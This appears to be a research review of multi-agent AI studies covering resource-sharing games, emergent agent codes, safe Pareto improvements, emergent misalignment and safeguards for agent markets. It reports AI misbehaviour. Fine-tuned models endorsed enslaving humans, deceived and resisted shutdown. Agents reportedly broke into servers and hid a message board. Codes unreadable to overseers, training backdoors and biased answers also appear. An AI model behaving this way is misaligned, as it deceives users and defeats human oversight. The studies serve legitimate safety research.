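The Toronto and Washington researchers study how language models behave in a dilemma. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five copies of a model share a resource for twelve months. In one version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. The five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

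Most of the models never sustained the resource for the full year. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 8 of 15 runs, or 53.3%. When Piatti and colleagues brought a greedy newcomer into an established GPT-4o group, the rate fell to 33.3% and the total harvest fell by nearly half. Agents did considerably better when asked to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. These models are now outdated, and much of their failure came from being unable to think several months ahead. Newer models are far better at this.

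A 2026 extension, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, suggests that better institutions can also help. Five agents write and vote on rules that the software enforces, including fines for large catches, transfers of fish between members and expulsion. Self-government raised the survival rate of the whole group by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but this advantage disappeared when the catch could not feed all five.

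Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied contributions to a common pot in a simulation called SanctSim. Seven agents each received 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. Every token in the pot grew to 1.6 tokens, which the group's members shared equally. In a group of seven, a contributor therefore got back only about 0.23 of each token it put in, although everyone would be better off if everyone contributed. Agents could choose a group that allowed sanctions, where they could spend one token to either give another member one token or fine it three.

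Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning may make models less cooperative. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, while Llama 3.3, which has no special training in step-by-step reasoning, contributed 18.7. People in an earlier experiment contributed 18.3. They also punished more than they rewarded, while models without reasoning training did the opposite.

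Newer results suggest that reasoning is only part of the explanation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four dilemmas for *CoopEval*, a joint project of FOCAL and Jin's lab. The recent models, including those that didn't reason before answering, almost always defected in single-round games. The researchers then changed the rules to see what would restore cooperation. In the table, 0% means that every player defects and 100% that every player cooperates. The last column shows the results after simulated users kept switching to whichever models earned more.

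| Change to the game | How it works | Share of the possible gain | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | Partners change, but players see a partner's past behaviour | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | The same players meet again | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | Players may let a third party choose for them, by rules known in advance | 70% | 100% |
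| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% | Almost 100% |

Contracts did best, but they require an enforcer. Reputation did worst, which is a problem for open markets where agents mostly meet strangers. The models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history, and they did worse when they could see more of a partner's past.

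### Cooperation with strangers

The groups in GovSim normally consist of copies of one model, so the results provide little evidence of how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024 and sponsored by the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind, was designed to test this. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and contestants wrote only the software around it, such as its memory.

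In the contest's scenarios, agents haggled over fruit, organised strikes, negotiated an alliance between villages, chose a pub with friends and competed on a reality show. Contestants could practise on public versions, but the final test used new scenarios and unfamiliar partners. In some scenarios most of the players were copies of the submitted agent, and in others it joined a group of mostly unfamiliar agents.

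The agents' average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of these demands lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Only five agents clearly beat the baseline, a simple "rational" agent. The best agents stood out mainly for their persuasiveness, which is a slight concern because a persuasive agent can also manipulate.

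Several contestants reported much higher scores during practice than in the final test. Smith and colleagues therefore suspect that some agents were overfitted to the practice scenarios, and warn that the low scores may not reflect a basic limit of language models. The contest also used a single small model from 2024, so the scores may not apply to current agents.

### Languages that people can't read

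In most of these experiments, the agents either communicate in plain English or don't communicate at all. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would keep using plain English under pressure to be brief. In its scenario, one agent can see and treat a sick alien but doesn't know the cures. A second agent knows the cures but can't see the patient. Each character they send uses up a second of the patient's time. The researchers chose an alien because models relied on their existing medical knowledge when the patient was human.

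The main experiment had 120 runs of 15 rounds, with agents based on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some pairs could use 2,000 characters per round and others only 150. Half of the pairs could also discuss their performance between rounds, which didn't count towards the limit. Pairs with 2,000 characters stuck to English and usually saved their alien patient. Pairs with 150 characters often invented codes if they could confer between rounds. One GPT-5.4 pair used "@L12gA" to mean sounding a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds. Most patients in the 150-character setting still died.

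The codes had something like grammar, since agents could often understand new combinations of familiar parts. Newcomers could also learn the codes by watching, without seeing the discussions in which the original pair agreed on their meanings. Llama 3.3 never invented a language, but it could partly learn one that Claude Sonnet helped create.

Earlier research on secret messages between AIs, some of it by Schroeder de Witt, mostly gave agents a monitor to evade. These agents had none and developed codes only to save time. This matters for oversight because a company that pays for every word its agents exchange gives them a similar reason to be brief. An overseer with access to the discussion channel where the agents worked out their codes could have decoded the messages. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out, though, that a real overseer may not see what the messages refer to, may have little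 time, and can't count on the agents to answer questions.

### Whether the games predict real behaviour

The main criticism of this research is that deployed agents don't play games with a handful of moves and a payoff table. The experiments give this some support, because GPT-4o behaved very differently in two versions of the same dilemma. In SanctSim, it contributed 69% of its tokens to the pot and never kept nearly everything for itself. In *CoopEval*, without any added mechanism, it refused to contribute about 80% of the time. SanctSim's game had many rounds, allowed rewards and gave the model no goal, while *CoopEval*'s had one round and an instruction to maximise points. Both results may be right, but a company couldn't learn much from either about how GPT-4o would behave in its supply chain.

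Famous games are also common in the models' training data. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is one reason models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that disguising the strategies' code barely reduced models' accuracy, so the models weren't just recognising names. They acknowledge, though, that published strategies may have influenced the programs the models wrote.

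Tewolde and colleagues argue more generally that contracts and repeated dealings give even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate, so their effect shouldn't depend on whether a model is nice. This argument supports the theory better than it supports the measured rates. All four mechanisms can in theory support full cooperation among rational players, but in practice contracts recovered 80% of the possible gain and reputation less than a third. An engineer can reasonably use the theory to decide which mechanisms to try, but would have to measure how a particular model responds.

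Another response is to vary the game and see which behaviour persists. Kundu and colleagues changed the payoffs and the wording. Some models behaved consistently, but others cooperated much less when the prompt described the players' differences instead of their similarities.

*AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), an article by GlossoGen's researchers for the funder Schmidt Sciences, cites an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, set up a hidden message board and developed shorthand on it. The incident shows that agents invent conventions outside the laboratory, but one uncontrolled case can't show that the pressures in GlossoGen's experiment were the cause.

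None of the experiments above compared a model's score in a game with the same model's behaviour in deployment. A proper test would use the games to make predictions before looking at deployed agents. The operator of an agent marketplace could randomly assign some pairs of agents enforceable contracts and give others only each other's trading history. If *CoopEval*'s results carry over, the first group should gain much more. GlossoGen's results imply that shorthand should appear in company logs mainly where messages are costly and agents can confer afterwards. A firm could also recreate the lake game by giving its agents a shared pool of computing time, then check whether the models that preserve the fish also leave enough computing time for the others.

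## The Center on Long-Term Risk's work on preventing catastrophic conflict between AIs

The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that AI systems powerful enough to fight a war could fail to agree on how to divide something they both want. Such failures would be rarer and much worse than those in the university experiments, where the worst outcome is a lost bargain or a depleted lake. The s-risks that concern the center most are cases in which somebody deliberately creates suffering during a conflict between AIs.

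A threat works best when it targets what the other side cares about most. If an AI faithfully serves people who want to prevent suffering, a rival can threaten to cause a great deal of suffering. If the rival has bound itself to carry out the threat and the first AI still refuses, the suffering happens, although nobody wanted it for its own sake. The rival may be serving its own principal just as faithfully. Alignment may even make matters worse by showing a rival what to threaten.

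In a 2022 series of posts for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni discussed two ways very capable AIs could end up at war. The AIs might fail to avoid a war that both want to avoid, or they might not regard the war as costly, even though people would. The Center's two current streams of research roughly match these possibilities. One develops safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) for AIs that want to avoid the costs of conflict but can't agree on terms. The other studies how models acquire malicious characters in training.

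### Two demands for 60%

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center published in April 2026, gives an example of how commitments can backfire. Two AIs are bargaining over a resource, and each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in 60% before seeing the other's commitment, so that their successors demand a total of 120%.

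This can happen even if neither AI is reckless. Suppose an even split gives each side 50. If only one side locks in a demand, the other gives way and gets 40, leaving 60 for the first. If both lock in, they go to war and each ends up with 10. Locking in therefore gains a side 10 if the other hasn't done so (60 instead of 50) and loses it 30 if the other has (10 instead of 40), so it is better on average when the chance that the other side has already locked in is below 25%. If both sides put that chance at 20%, both lock in and they go to war.

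To try to solve this problem, each AI could include an escape clause, promising to drop its demand if it finds that the other has made an incompatible one. But DiGiovanni points out that a rival could exploit such a clause by demanding a lot and waiting for the first AI to back down. Each side might therefore prefer a commitment without an escape clause.

### Cheaper conflict with the same demands

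If such clashes can't always be prevented, one could try to make them less destructive. In an illustrative bargain, agreement gives each side 50 and war gives each 10. The table shows what each side can expect if a new arrangement makes clashes less destructive.

| Situation | Payoff from a clash | Chance of a clash | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| War costs as much as usual | 10 | 20% | 42 |
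| Clashes cost less, demands stay the same | 35 | 20% | 47 |
| Clashes cost less, both sides become bolder | 35 | 60% | 41 |

The less destructive clash is worth 5 to each side if their demands don't change. But a side with less to lose from a clash has less reason to moderate its demands. If clashes occur more than about 53% of the time, the arrangement leaves both sides worse off than the risk of a full war did. This resembles moral hazard in insurance, where people take less care of things they have insured. The parties therefore need to reduce the harm from conflict while still bargaining as if it were unchanged.

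The formal theory of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). In their model, each player hands a game over to a representative and by default tells it to play as well as it can. The players could instead agree to rule out some moves and have their representatives value the outcomes differently. Some of these instructions are SPIs, meaning that they make the players better off however the representatives would have played, so nobody has to estimate who would have won. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, under certain assumptions about how the representatives play, finding such instructions is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large game.

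*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this can work in Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight at each other. Before they start, the drivers agree to play a substitute game on paper and let its result decide what they do on the road.

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the substitute game |
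|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, the most either driver could win in the original game. No payoff falls, and because all the differences shrink by the same proportion, a driver who would have dared before has as much reason to dare now. Both drivers will still prefer the substitute even if they disagree completely about who would have backed down. The extra value comes from another move, in which the second driver concedes outright, leaving the first with 8 and the second with nothing. The second driver would normally never choose this move, but it becomes worthwhile if the first has committed to sharing the 8.

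If both drivers dare on paper, they draw lots and still crash for real 5 times in 12, which makes the expected payoff −2. If they agreed never to crash, daring would carry too little risk and they might both dare more often, as in the bargaining example.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose replacing real crashes with fines. If both drivers choose to dare, they both swerve instead and each pays 12 to an outsider, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. The outsider pays the drivers in advance for the right to collect these fines, and the drivers keep that payment whatever happens. If each driver dares one time in six, both dare once in 36 games on average, so the right to the combined fine of 24 is worth about 0.67. Only the outsider needs to estimate how likely the drivers are to clash.

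### Surrogate goals and simulated wars

Threats need a somewhat different method, called a "surrogate goal". According to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the method in 2016 while working at the Center, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with a story about Alice and Bob. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. But Bob has given his AI agent an added goal, to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as Alice spending it on the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She loses nothing by switching, because this costs her the same and Bob's agent is equally likely to give in. If the agent refuses and Alice burns the money,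 Bob's business is unharmed.

Bob could instead have told his agent never to give in to threats, but that would have hurt Alice, who might have tried to commit to her threat first. With a surrogate goal, her threat is as likely to succeed as before. But if the agent cares equally about the surrogate and the real harm, Alice has no positive reason to switch to threatening the surrogate. DiGiovanni therefore recommends that the agent care slightly more about the surrogate, which makes the harmless threat a little more attractive to Alice.

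Another SPI replaces a real war with a simulated one. The AIs make the same demands as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they abide by the result of the simulation. In a related example, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. The first demands a 50% share. The second demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With a "renegotiation" SPI, both keep these demands and still fail to agree, but each then proposes that they fight without the doomsday device. They still end up in conflict, but both prefer this to a conflict in which the device is used.

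In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied when an AI would want to renegotiate. The players in their games use programs that can read each other's code. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that will renegotiate. Each also does at least as well as in the efficient outcome it likes least, which is roughly what it would get by giving way completely. They proved that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this.

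### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues also tested whether language models can behave as a surrogate goal requires. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario had a second version in which the threatener would burn the same amount of its own money, and a third with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario. A model with a perfect surrogate goal would give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as to the original threat, and would ignore the pointless one.

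The researchers compared several ways to produce this behaviour. The simplest was a prompt explaining surrogate goals. Another was to fine-tune the model to answer surrogate and ordinary threats alike. A third method had three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as the matching ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. They also tried this method with a model they had fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

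Fine-tuning matched the two responses best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. An agent that took its surrogate goal too seriously might, for example, campaign against an artist who burns banknotes. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning and more than 10% for the simple prompt when models answered without reasoning first. The three-step method therefore seems the best overall.

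The results come from old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The task was also easier than a real negotiation, since the agent could only give in or refuse. If it could also run adverts in reply to Alice's, it would be unclear what the matching response to burning money should be. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and many gave in to pointless ones as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to write prompts to correct both problems. Most importantly, nobody played Alice, so the experiments show that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless one.

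### Would AIs agree to SPIs?

Belief matters because Alice loses her leverage if she makes the surrogate threat and Bob's agent secretly doesn't care about burnt money. DiGiovanni suggests compensating her for the doubt. For example, the agent could be as likely to give in to a threat to burn $100 as to a threat of adverts that would cost her $120.

Simulated wars need more trust because each AI has to check how the other would have bargained without the arrangement. Otherwise, a rival could raise its demands and rely on the simulation to protect it. Proving what a large neural network will do is already hard, and proving what it would have done in other circumstances is harder. DiGiovanni hopes that surrogate goals will avoid this problem because the other side might need to verify only the change of goal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises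 that others can verify afterwards. Such promises suit parties who expect to meet again and can punish a breach, but they would be of little use if a breach led to a war that destroyed one of the parties.

Even parties who trust each other may want different safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which recreates the original bargaining problem. In a 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. SPIs were available much more often, and brought larger gains, when players could pay each other. But payments also tended to make agreeing on one SPI harder, because players could argue over how to divide the gains. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's result partly solves this problem, though it relies on assumptions about beliefs that DiGiovanni now wants to relax or understand better.

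The moral-hazard problem is also unsolved. A rival will join an SPI only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, but researchers disagree about how to test this. An AI passes one test if it makes the same demand whether or not its rival joins. It passes another if it makes the demand it would have made had it known in advance that the rival would refuse. Suppose an AI demands 60% from every rival because it expects most to accept a simulated war, but would have demanded 50% from a rival it knew would refuse. It passes the first test but fails the second, and a rival that refuses the SPI now faces a greater risk of real war. If the second test is the right one, developers may need to install surrogate goals before they settle how their AIs will bargain.

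Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the argument for surrogate goals. They may be better for Bob than his default instructions, but he might still prefer other instructions, such as ones that make his agent stubborn.

### The 2026 agenda

The most obvious objection to the programme is that AIs clever enough to wage such wars would also be clever enough to invent SPIs. DiGiovanni largely agrees and expects AIs to use them by default. The case for working on them now is that early AIs or their developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, if a developer forbade its AI to change its values without human approval and a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when humans can't be consulted, and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. A developer might reasonably worry more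 about that risk, since a misaligned AI could have a motive to claim that nobody was available.

The agenda has three parts. The first is to evaluate whether current models make commitments that rule out SPIs, fail to suggest an SPI when one would clearly help, or reason badly about SPIs. DiGiovanni plans to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations in which agents delegate to subagents. The Center has posted a brief report on its first evaluations of models' willingness to make commitments that rule out SPIs. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives guidance on the next steps, but only a "rough sense" of which behaviour is unambiguously bad. Until researchers settle that, a model's failure rate will be hard to interpret. DiGiovanni also expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure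 how much can be learned about future models from today's.

The second part is conceptual research on the problems above, along with a short written case for technical staff at AI companies. The Center would ask them to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort, without asking for far-reaching changes to training. The third part is preparation for AIs to do much of the research. DiGiovanni has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given plenty of background material, and the Center is building a benchmark to track their progress. It plans to keep the benchmark private for now because companies could use it to train models to reason better in general.

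Promoting SPIs could also backfire. An AI trained to avoid hasty commitments might put off a commitment that would have made an SPI possible, and AIs that expect SPIs to protect them might bargain harder from the start. This is partly why DiGiovanni wants to correct narrow, obvious mistakes and leave models' general bargaining style alone. This precaution is sensible, but it limits how much the programme can achieve.

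### Malicious personas and spite

SPIs can help only if both sides want to avoid the damage of conflict, and a spiteful AI, which counts another's loss as its own gain, may not want to. Suppose each side values an outcome at its own payoff minus half of the other's. In the earlier bargain, agreement is then worth 25 to each side and war is worth 5, so the benefit of peace falls from 40 to 20. If each side subtracts the whole of the other's payoff, peace and war are both worth zero. No outcome can then be better than another for both sides, so no SPI exists.

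The Center's other research stream therefore concerns the characters, or personas, that models acquire in training. Its best-known result is from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues, including Niels Warncke of the Center on Long-Term Risk, fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. A later version in *Nature* reports misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so it seems to depend on what the examples imply about the character of whoever wrote the code, and not only on the code.

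Later experiments produced the same effect with milder training data. Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on over a thousand examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The tasks were harmless, such as writing poetry, but GPT-4.1 went on to fantasise about becoming a dictator and tried to avoid shutdown. Anders Cairns Woodruff trained the same model only to express unpopular tastes in subjects such as music and architecture, and 15.9% of its answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. These results are worrying because they suggest that removing openly harmful examples from the training data may not prevent models from developing bad characters.

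One possible remedy is inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues described in 2025. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and they remove it when they test the model. For example, if every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, a model instructed to speak Spanish during training learns to use capitals but answers in English once the instruction is removed. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The method also reduced emergent misalignment. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, Anthropic found in concurrent and later work that the method works against reward hacking and the broader misalignment that results from it.

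Later work by the Center's researchers makes the remedy look less reliable. Riché and Warncke found that part of the apparent benefit may arise because the model ties what it learns to the exact wording of the training prompt. When they varied the wording, both the good and the bad behaviour carried over more to ordinary use. The method can also leave a backdoor, so that a prompt resembling the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait. In 2026, the Center's researchers and their collaborators proposed two refinements to reduce this problem, one of which mixes in safe examples with ordinary prompts.

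The research closest to the Center's original concern is about whether competition makes models spiteful. In a constant-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss. A model that wants to win therefore behaves the same way as one that wants its opponent to lose, and training by reward can't distinguish them. The difference would appear only in situations where both sides could gain. The Center has investigated whether models trained on constant-sum games become spiteful elsewhere, but it had not published the work by the end of 2025, and its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) doesn't list the work among publications for the first half of that year. The link between competitive training and spite remains a plausible hypothesis for which the Center has published no supporting result.

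### A small group between two fields

Some of this work is arguably no longer multi-agent research. The SPI stream clearly still is, but most persona experiments involve one model answering questions. For example, Warncke contributed to a 2026 study of a problem between a model and its user. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 rated an AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the company was OpenAI.

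The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* lists three candidates for its main empirical project: personas, the behaviour of models in long interactions with other agents, and AI assistants for strategy research. The Center chose personas, which fitted its aim of finding a project that other safety researchers would recognise and that could lead to work with AI companies. Several groups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have followed up the work on emergent misalignment. The multi-agent option was also attractive because agents that talk for a long time may lead each other into situations far from anything in their safety training. The persona work may still help to prevent conflict if spite is a common result of training, but it doesn't test what happens when two spiteful models interact.

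The Center also changed leaders twice in 2025. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January, and Tristan Cook took over as managing director and Mia Taylor as research director. Taylor left in August for Forethought, another research organisation, partly because of ethical differences with the Center. Taylor does not hold the suffering-focused view of ethics, which gives special priority to reducing suffering (Taylor, 2025, *Summer Update 2025*). Cook continued to lead the Center, with Warncke in charge of empirical research.

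Few people at the Center work on SPIs. In its 2026 update, the Center describes its capacity as "very limited" and blames this for slow progress. Of the eight fellows who joined that summer, six worked on personas and only one on SPIs. In August the Center planned a four-week online course on SPIs, partly to find people it might hire.

The Center's plans have also become more modest. At the end of 2025, it intended to turn its SPI proposals into concrete requests to AI companies. At a workshop in February 2026, outside experts stressed the need to clarify the concepts and look for unambiguously bad behaviour in models, and both have priority in the April agenda. The Center has since decided to narrow the persona stream to malevolent personas, which brings it closer to the concern about spite. DiGiovanni's SPI plans for 2027 are provisional. The Center is still collecting experts' views on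 them and wouldn't be surprised if its priorities changed again.

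## Google DeepMind's proposal to make agent markets safe by design

Researchers at Google DeepMind are studying what rules a market would need if millions of AI agents bought, sold and negotiated for people and companies. The Center on Long-Term Risk, by contrast, studies how a few very powerful AIs might bargain without disaster. The DeepMind researchers first set out an answer in *Virtual Agent Economies* in September 2025. The paper carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own, so its proposals are not company commitments.

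### Sandboxes and permeability

The researchers use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by their permeability, meaning how easily the sandbox economy and the human economy can affect each other. The examples below illustrate the four combinations.

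| | Mostly sealed off | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | An experimental market with play money | A licensed agent market whose currency people can exchange within limits |
| Spontaneous | Agents that trade computing time with each other because paying people is too awkward | Agents that shop, trade and negotiate in existing markets |

The DeepMind researchers expect a spontaneous and permeable economy by default, because one will form if agents join the markets people already use. Their main cautionary example is the flash crash of 2010. They also expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants haggle much faster than people can follow. A slightly better assistant could then win a small advantage thousands of times a day.

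The researchers propose only a partial barrier around the market, because agents that couldn't affect the outside world would not be worth paying for. For example, agents could use their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash in the agent market would not immediately empty people's bank accounts. Automated overseers would flag suspicious trades, a second automated tier could freeze accounts while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases.

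Keeping everyone behind the barrier is difficult, and *Virtual Agent Economies* acknowledges that no single actor controls its permeability. Each company has a reason to leave, because its agents can avoid the checks and delays by trading elsewhere, while everybody shares the risk of a crash. The paper mentions that governments could ban dealings with unregistered agents. Without some such rule, agents could trade outside even a well-designed market and leave it unused.

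### Equal budgets and public missions

A stable market could still be unfair. The researchers cite preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. As a remedy, they adapt the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of giving everyone the same budget and auctioning scarce resources, such as computing power or access to private data. The outcome is fair if it passes the "envy test", meaning nobody would prefer somebody else's purchases and leftover money to their own.

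Suppose a physics lab and a clinic each receive 100 credits, and their agents bid for 10 hours of fast computing and 20 queries to a medical database.

| | Physics lab | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one computing hour | 4 | 2 |
| Value of one database query | 1 | 2 |
| Value of an equal split (5 hours and 10 queries) | 30 | 30 |
| Purchase at 10 credits per hour and 5 per query | 10 hours | 20 queries |
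| Value of own purchase | 40 | 40 |
| Value of the other's purchase | 20 | 20 |

At these prices everything sells and both spend their whole budget. Each does better than with an equal split, and neither envies the other. If the lab had 500 credits, the prices would rise to 40 and 10. The lab would buy all the computing time and half the queries, leaving the clinic with only 10 queries. The clinic would value those at 20 and the lab's purchases at 40, so the result would fail the envy test.

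The researchers concede that even with equal budgets, a better agent may bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need some other arrangement. The scheme also depends on the barrier around the market, because the budgets are no longer equal if the lab can buy extra credits with ordinary money.

The researchers' second proposal is a "mission economy", a market arranged so that agents earn money by contributing to a goal the public has chosen, such as limiting climate change. The idea comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on how governments can steer markets. An agent might earn credits for a verified contribution and pass some to other agents whose work it used. The researchers suggest testing agent economies on small missions first, such as running a university campus's energy grid or sharing water in one farming district.

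The paper also reports critics' objections that missions can oversimplify a problem, give officials too much control and favour particular industries, and that in many areas they have yet to deliver results. Agents may be easier to steer than people, but they may also exploit flaws in how the market measures success. For example, an agent paid for every ton of emissions it reports avoiding would profit from reporting cuts that never happened.

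### General intelligence from a patchwork of agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. Its developer could in principle test it before release. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence might instead appear first in a network of narrower agents, which they call a "patchwork AGI".

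Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent finds the company's filings, a second extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse them, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results. None of the four could produce the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because running the most powerful model on every task is wasteful. Businesses often use a cheaper model that is good enough, and shared protocols make it easier for specialised agents to find and hire one another.

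A safety tester who examined each agent separately would correctly conclude that none of them could write the report, but would miss what the group can do. No developer might be responsible for testing the group either, since its members could belong to different companies. A group could also gain such abilities suddenly if somebody released a better program for dividing up work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose watching for groups that routinely solve many kinds of problems that no member could solve alone, and for clusters of agents whose connections become dense and lasting.

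The most direct test so far found no such ability. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied MoltBook, a social network with over two million agents. The researchers planted disguised agents that posted difficult exam questions, problems whose clues were spread across several contributors, and simple tasks such as counting in sequence. On the difficult questions, the network did far worse than a single leading model. Most posts received no reply, though the agents that did respond often combined the clues correctly.

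Large numbers of agents alone evidently don't produce collective intelligence. But nobody pays MoltBook's agents to answer or assigns them roles, whereas the patchwork hypothesis concerns agents that delegate to and hire one another. Tomašev and colleagues had also predicted that if connecting agents remained expensive, the network would stay sparse and the risk would be delayed.

The progress of single models is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Tomašev and colleagues supported it by observing that most models could not handle software tasks longer than about three hours. By late 2026, the strongest models often completed tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One such model, with the right tools, can do all four jobs in the financial report. Companies also run large teams of agents built on the same model. The agents divide up work but often have the same underlying abilities,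 and a single operator can test the whole team, set its permissions and shut it down.

*Distributional AGI Safety* mentions copies of a single model and fully automated firms, so on a loose reading these teams are patchworks too. A stricter reading requires general ability to come from specialists with different owners, and the events of 2026 offer little support for that. Cheap specialists may still do much of the routine work, but the biggest advances have come from general models.

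Tomašev and colleagues argue that their safeguards would be useful either way, since general systems with different owners will also deal with one another. This argument is convincing for safeguards against collusion and cascading failures, but less so for measures to stop weak agents from combining into a strong one, because the individual agents may already be strong, perhaps stronger than the automated systems that oversee them.

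### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose 27 kinds of safeguard in four layers, so that one layer might catch what another misses.

| Layer | Proposed mechanisms | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Insulation, incentives for safe behaviour, tamper-proof records, circuit breakers, agent identities, reputation and deposits, automatic contracts, restricted roles, filtering of hostile content, limits on runaway growth in capability | Small simulations of taxes, circuit breakers, audits, reputation and deposits; the complete market remains a proposal |
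| Safety of each agent | Resistance to attack, reliable shutdown, containment, alignment, interpretability, defences against malicious prompts | Routine use of alignment training on single models; open problems in containment and interpretability |
| Monitoring and oversight | Live tracking of systemic risk, independent human overseers, detection of emerging AGI, simulated attacks, tools for investigating failures | Simulated attacks on single models; no proven way to detect an emerging patchwork AGI |
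| Regulation | Legal liability, safety standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international coordination, protection of the overseers from capture | Precedents in company law and finance; versions for groups of agents are mostly proposals |

The market layer contains the most new ideas. One is to charge agents for harm they cause to others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with 95% redundant text, which makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, and a low fee for adding new and verifiable information. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it malicious or negligent. Circuit breakers would slow individual agents when activity looked dangerous and, in an emergency, pause all but essential activity.

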